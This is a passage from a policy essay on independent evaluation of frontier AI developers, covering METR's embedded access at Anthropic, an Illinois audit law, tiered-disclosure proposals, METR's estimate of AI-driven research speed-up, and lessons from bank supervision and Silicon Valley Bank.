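Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably not meet that condition. The group also demanded broad access, control over findings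 and protection from retaliation.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it still depends on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they told readers that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The investigation also took six days instead of the planned two, and the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. An investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to be tactful and could have demanded the missing transcripts.

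Anthropic's levels of access create a similar incentive. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. An evaluator that wants to publish without approval therefore has to earn Anthropic's trust while evaluating its models.

### A voluntary accord and a compulsory audit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It does not specify how to conduct the evaluations, so a company can choose the reviewer and the questions and still claim to have complied. OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that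 OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge.

Under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It checks whether the company substantially complies with the act, including the company's own safety framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

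An audit like this could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI claimed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the Midas Project could not see the tests behind that claim. An auditor could have asked for the tests and told the public whether they supported the claim, while keeping the results confidential.

The Illinois law also avoids one failure of New York City's hiring law, under which some employers paid for bias audits and then refused to publish them. In Illinois, a developer can't withhold a bad audit by claiming that the law doesn't apply to its particular use of a model. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit tests compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a developer with weak rules can pass easily. If the state receives only the redacted report, its officials will know no more than the public unless they investigate.

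### Which facts go to whom

Most of these arrangements give different information to different audiences, an approach known as tiered disclosure. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out one version, partly at Google DeepMind. They divide a developer's information into three categories:

- Information about development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and compute, would go only to government.
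- Information about risks and harms, such as test results, incidents and near misses, would go to government, other developers and independent experts.
- Information about safeguards, including cases where they failed, would go to the same three groups.

A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues also want the government bodies that receive the reports to be secure, technically competent, legally empowered and independent. They concede that governments would need time and talent to develop all four qualities.

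They acknowledge that their categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is a safeguard but also makes the model a better product. Their scheme therefore implies both sharing the technique with rivals, because it is a safeguard, and withholding it, because it improves the product.

Charnock and colleagues sort information about internal deployment by how much detail each audience needs. A developer could tell auditors at once which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It could publish how its use of computing power is shifting without giving the amounts. It would report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Delay is attractive because many secrets lose their value quickly, but a warning that arrives three months late may be of little use.

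METR's proposal of October 2026 deals more with the evaluator's rights. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These measures would let readers judge how far to trust a report even when they can't see the evidence.

Sharing confidential information with more recipients also increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) trains new staff with mock questioning about confidential matters, labels documents by six levels of confidentiality, and lets only the researchers involved in an evaluation see the model's answers. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several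 leading developers is an obvious target.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The rate at which AI speeds up a company's own AI development is an example of how these tiers work in practice. If AI does a growing share of that work, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than legislators expect. Competitors would also like to know how much faster the company is getting and, above all, how it is doing so.

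Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the speed-up was.

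METR then spent about 11 weeks on its own assessment, with access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Its main measure was how quickly Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks. It compared the period since October 2025 with the period before:

speed-up = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

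Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. This figure is hard to take at face value because the models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster work on one task does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in its previous risk report, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

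Outsiders could hardly have discovered the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up much, apart from one jump. That argument no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. This is good evidence for reading (b), that someone independent must have the information.

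Regulators may have learned less than METR did. The European code requires developers to describe how they use a model to build other models, but not to measure the speed-up. California receives summaries of any assessments developers have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. Kolt and colleagues would have given government the most information, but in this case METR, a non-profit with no power over Anthropic, probably had more than any government did. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that in October Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer look.

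The public eventually got METR's conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe what kinds of evidence were missing, and it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which readers would need in order to predict whether it will continue.

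Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a good reason to withhold methods, but a weaker reason to have described an estimate of almost two as less than two in August, since a competitor could learn little from the size of the speed-up about how to achieve it.

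The public did not have the evidence, but it did learn that METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without a right to publish, METR could have told only Anthropic. McCandlish has promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stands against its own policy. Nobody with power over Anthropic is known to have demanded the measures or the report because of METR's findings.

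### What bank supervision suggests

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Bank examiners also work for agencies that can give orders, and a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access.

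US law keeps bank examiners' findings and ratings confidential, and a bank may not publish the findings or ratings it receives. The rule encourages bankers to be frank about their problems and prevents a bad rating from starting a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money before the bank fails. Confidentiality did not prevent a run on Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

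Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review the following month that criticized both the bank's managers and the Fed. Supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found faults, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had lowered their rating of its management in the summer of 2022, more than six months before the collapse. Confidentiality had not deprived them of information, and they had the power to act. But customers, investors and members of Congress could not see how many faults were still open, so they could not ask why the Fed was taking so long.

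Publishing the lower rating might have forced the managers to raise money while investors were still willing to provide it. It might also have caused the run earlier. About 94 per cent of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so most large customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The run in March began after the bank itself announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital.

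Most people had also overlooked a public warning. The bank's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion in unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Few customers reacted until March, when very many did so at once. The case therefore counts against reading (c), that other arrangements can replace publication, but it hardly shows that publication would have worked better.

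Publishing test results can work better when a remedy is ready. In 2009 the Fed published stress test results for 19 large banks, which showed that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The news did not start a run, partly because the government had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

An AI developer is much less exposed to a run than a bank. Some customers might leave after a bad report, but they would not bring the company down overnight by all demanding their money back. Publication is dangerous mainly because attackers could learn about a weakness or competitors could speed up, and both risks depend mostly on technical detail. They are good reasons to keep an evaluator's evidence secret, but much weaker reasons to hide that an evaluator found a serious fault the company has not repaired.

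The case for confidentiality is still strong where it makes people more candid. Anthropic was franker about the speed-up in its private risk report than in its public one, and it might not have written down its doubts if it had expected to publish them. But outsiders can't tell a diligent overseer from one that has come to serve the company it supervises if both only assure them that all is well. A regulator could make this easier to judge by publishing how many serious faults it has found at each developer, how long each has been open and whether it has ordered a repair. Publishing the count of 31 faults at Silicon Valley Bank might have started a run on the bank, but a similar disclosure about an AI developer would mostly lead to awkward questions for the developer and the regulator.
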